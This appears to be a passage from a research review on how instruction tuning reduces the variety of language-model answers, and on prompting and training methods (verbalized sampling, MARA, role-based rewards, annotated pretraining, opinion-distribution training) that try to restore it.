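On open-ended requests, the extra variety comes with lower quality scores. When a randomly chosen model gave 50 answers one at a time, 13.7 of them were distinct on average, and their average quality score was 4.9. When it listed all the answers it could, 27.8 were distinct, but the quality score fell to 3.7. The listed answers were much shorter, and the later ones in a list were worse. Some of the drop may be due to length alone, because the scores came from a reward model, and such models tend to give longer answers higher scores.

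In a separate test on stories, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried verbalized sampling on two small models and found no loss of quality compared with ordinary prompting. For Qwen2.5-7B, with premises from Reddit, it raised diversity from 30.2 to 42.1 and quality from 36.1 to 42.3 out of 100, according to two other language models. The paper's own method trains a model on several varied answers to each request, and the model learns to choose among them using random noise added to the input. This reached almost the same diversity (41.4) but higher quality (51.0). Across both models and two sets of prompts, verbalized sampling scored about 6 to 9 points lower on quality than the trained method.

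### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording the prompt is enough to recover the uncommon answers, using the 12 topics and 15 models from their study of metaphors. They compared their plain request for a metaphor with five alternatives. One added the word "creative", and three others asked the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The last told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach. Each model answered each version 50 times per topic.

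All five wordings spread the embeddings out. With the poet wording, the effective number of independent directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. A labelling model also sorted the answers by main idea. Among the answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% or 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to about 4, which could easily be chance.

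The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may contain original images that fit no category, and others may be muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality, so the experiment doesn't show which are which. It is good evidence that rewording makes a model's most common idea less frequent, but much weaker evidence that it brings back many others. Similarly, models that had to avoid their usual names for characters began to repeat new ones, such as "Hemlock".

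The experiment also weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument for fixing the problem in training, which rested partly on the failure of a sampling method called min-p to increase diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity either. Min-p's failure therefore doesn't show whether other changes made when the model is used would work.

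### How much of the base model's variety returns

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompts recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure measures how varied the answers were, not which answers were recovered, so a tuned model could reach two thirds of the base model's score with answers that the base model rarely gave.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled features of each story, such as its location and genre, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, a measure of their variety. They tried asking the tuned models to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several varied stories in one reply. Writing several stories together helped most, but no prompt made the tuned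 models' stories as varied as those of the base models.

The gap between base and tuned models also widened with size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the prompts as smaller ones. Both findings are consistent with larger models having more hidden variety to recover.

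Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of diversity cannot be addressed just by changing how someone uses the finished model. The results for stories support this if the goal is to match the base model. But the researchers tested switching off the models' written reasoning, which is a different change from asking for several answers. A recovery of two thirds is too large to fit the idea that training erased most of the alternatives. It is also unclear whether full recovery is desirable, since some of a base model's variety comes from stories that are poor or off topic.

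### Stated probabilities and real frequencies

Even a complete list of answers does not show how common each one is. If 70% of people say "yes" and 30% say "no", the list contains each answer once. The model's stated probabilities for each answer could supply the proportions if they were accurate.

The coffee example in *Verbalized Sampling* gives some reason for doubt. With the plain prompt, the model told the same joke about a mugged cup of coffee all five times. When it listed five jokes with probabilities, that joke was missing, and the highest probability was 18%. The listed probabilities therefore can't be the rates at which the model tells each joke by default.

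They might still help a model imitate people. In another of the paper's experiments, models played people whom another speaker was trying to persuade to donate to charity. Verbalized sampling brought the donations closer to those in 200 real conversations. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on such conversations. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and the program chose one. In one of the two best versions, the program chose at random and ignored the stated probabilities, so the improvement may come more from having several candidates than from accurate probabilities.

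Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared the percentages that models stated with real survey answers on subjects from vaccines to moral values. They used Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, which runs from 0 to 100. Without a description of a demographic group, the stated percentages of five models scored 80.1 on average, while the distributions from repeated sampling scored 64.0.

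Repeated sampling was at a disadvantage because it used only five answers per question. With five answers, even a model with exactly the right 70/30 split would miss the true share by 17 points on average and score about 83. The small samples explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. The result agrees with Meister and colleagues' finding that models describe opinion better than they simulate it.

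Kambhatla and colleagues then used human answers to train a statistical correction for the models' percentages. It raised the score by 16.3 points on average, and between one and ten examples could be enough, although results for some demographic groups got worse. However, on the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for the same five models are exactly 80.3, even though they come from different models and methods. The most likely explanation is that the correction often gave every option an equal share, whatever the model had answered. In those cases, the correction recovered nothing from the model, and the higher score reflects only how well an even split does on this measure.

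### Raising the reward for rare answers

Developers can also change the training itself. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the training target gives every good answer the same probability. For two answers A and B, this requires

r(B) − r(A) = β ln [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)].

MARA takes a good answer that already has a high probability in the reference model and raises the rewards of the other good answers until they satisfy this equation. Suppose three correct solutions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in the reference model, each has a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. MARA leaves the first reward at 1, raises the others to 1.07 and 1.18, and gives wrong answers no bonus. The target then gives each of the three correct solutions the same probability.

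GX-Chen and colleagues report that this correction increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. Sinha and colleagues propose a related correction called inverse probability scaling.

Equal shares of probability suit a search for proofs or new molecules, but they are wrong for simulating voters, where MARA would turn a 70/30 division of opinion into 50/50. MARA also equalises probability across texts rather than ideas, so an explanation with six good wordings would get three times the probability of one with two. It also cannot recover an answer that never appears among the model's attempts.

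*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that rewards variety directly. During training, the model answers each request in six numbered roles, with instructions as simple as "You are role 1". Each role earns a reward for answers that differ from those of the other five and pass a quality threshold. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the starting model, Qwen3-8B, named 18 different shades and the trained version named 40.

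The model's diversity score rose by 265% on new requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection. Across four sets of open-ended tasks, which included those requests as well as scientific ideas, the average gain was 155.5%. The method therefore transfers to other kinds of task, though with a smaller benefit. These scores probably overstate the benefit, because both they and the reward measure distance between embeddings. A second measure, based on entropy, rose by 94% on the same four sets. Scores on general tests of ability rose by 10.3 percentage points.

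### Annotating the training text

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. They added short notes to the pretraining text that describe features of each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. Their models learned to write a note before each passage. The examples for instruction tuning also contained notes, but tuning did not correct the models' errors on them. Tuning therefore taught the models to write an answer from a note but left their choice of notes much as it was after pretraining.

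The table shows the entropy of the stories' features for models of three sizes. The last row is the share of the ordinary loss that the method avoided.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tuning with annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

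The largest model avoided 85% of the loss, and its average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same as after ordinary tuning (62.3% against 62.4%). The method also generally increased diversity on three sets of everyday requests. But the same Qwen model wrote the notes and judged the stories, so the measure may favour the kinds of variety that the notes describe. Springer and colleagues also did not test whether the variety would remain after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

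The notes have to be present from pretraining onward. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model avoided just 23% of the loss. Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot recover this variety. That is true of their method, but *Forty Shades of Blue* reports large gains from post-training alone.

Using more examples in ordinary instruction tuning reduced variety further, whereas in the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, more examples brought models closer to the spread of human answers. This is probably because example answers for a chatbot cover a narrower range than individual survey answers.

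### Training on the spread of human opinion

Those survey experiments tested models on the questions they had trained on. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) also tested new questions. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer in OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.22 before training. Afterwards it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

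Changing the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so the original model's error came partly from concentrating too much probability on a few answers. Temperature cannot change the order of the answers by probability, so the trained model's further improvement to 0.13 suggests that it had learned something about which opinions are common. A comparison with an even split would make this clearer, since even splits do well on this measure.

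Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Training on almost any topic brought the answers on other topics closer to people's. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. Skobelev and colleagues cite a similar result by Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model on 1,000 survey records made its simulated answers more realistic on surveys that were not in its training data.

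The benefit was smaller for open-ended questions. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud* that 100 people had answered, such as what people read besides books. On new questions, training reduced the total variation distance by seven percentage points, but only to 67%. On a fifth of the new questions, the model gave none of the answers people had given.

Both kinds of training had side effects. After training on opinions, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on that test but cut off about a third of its stories early. It also told a wider variety of jokes but consistently left out the punchline.
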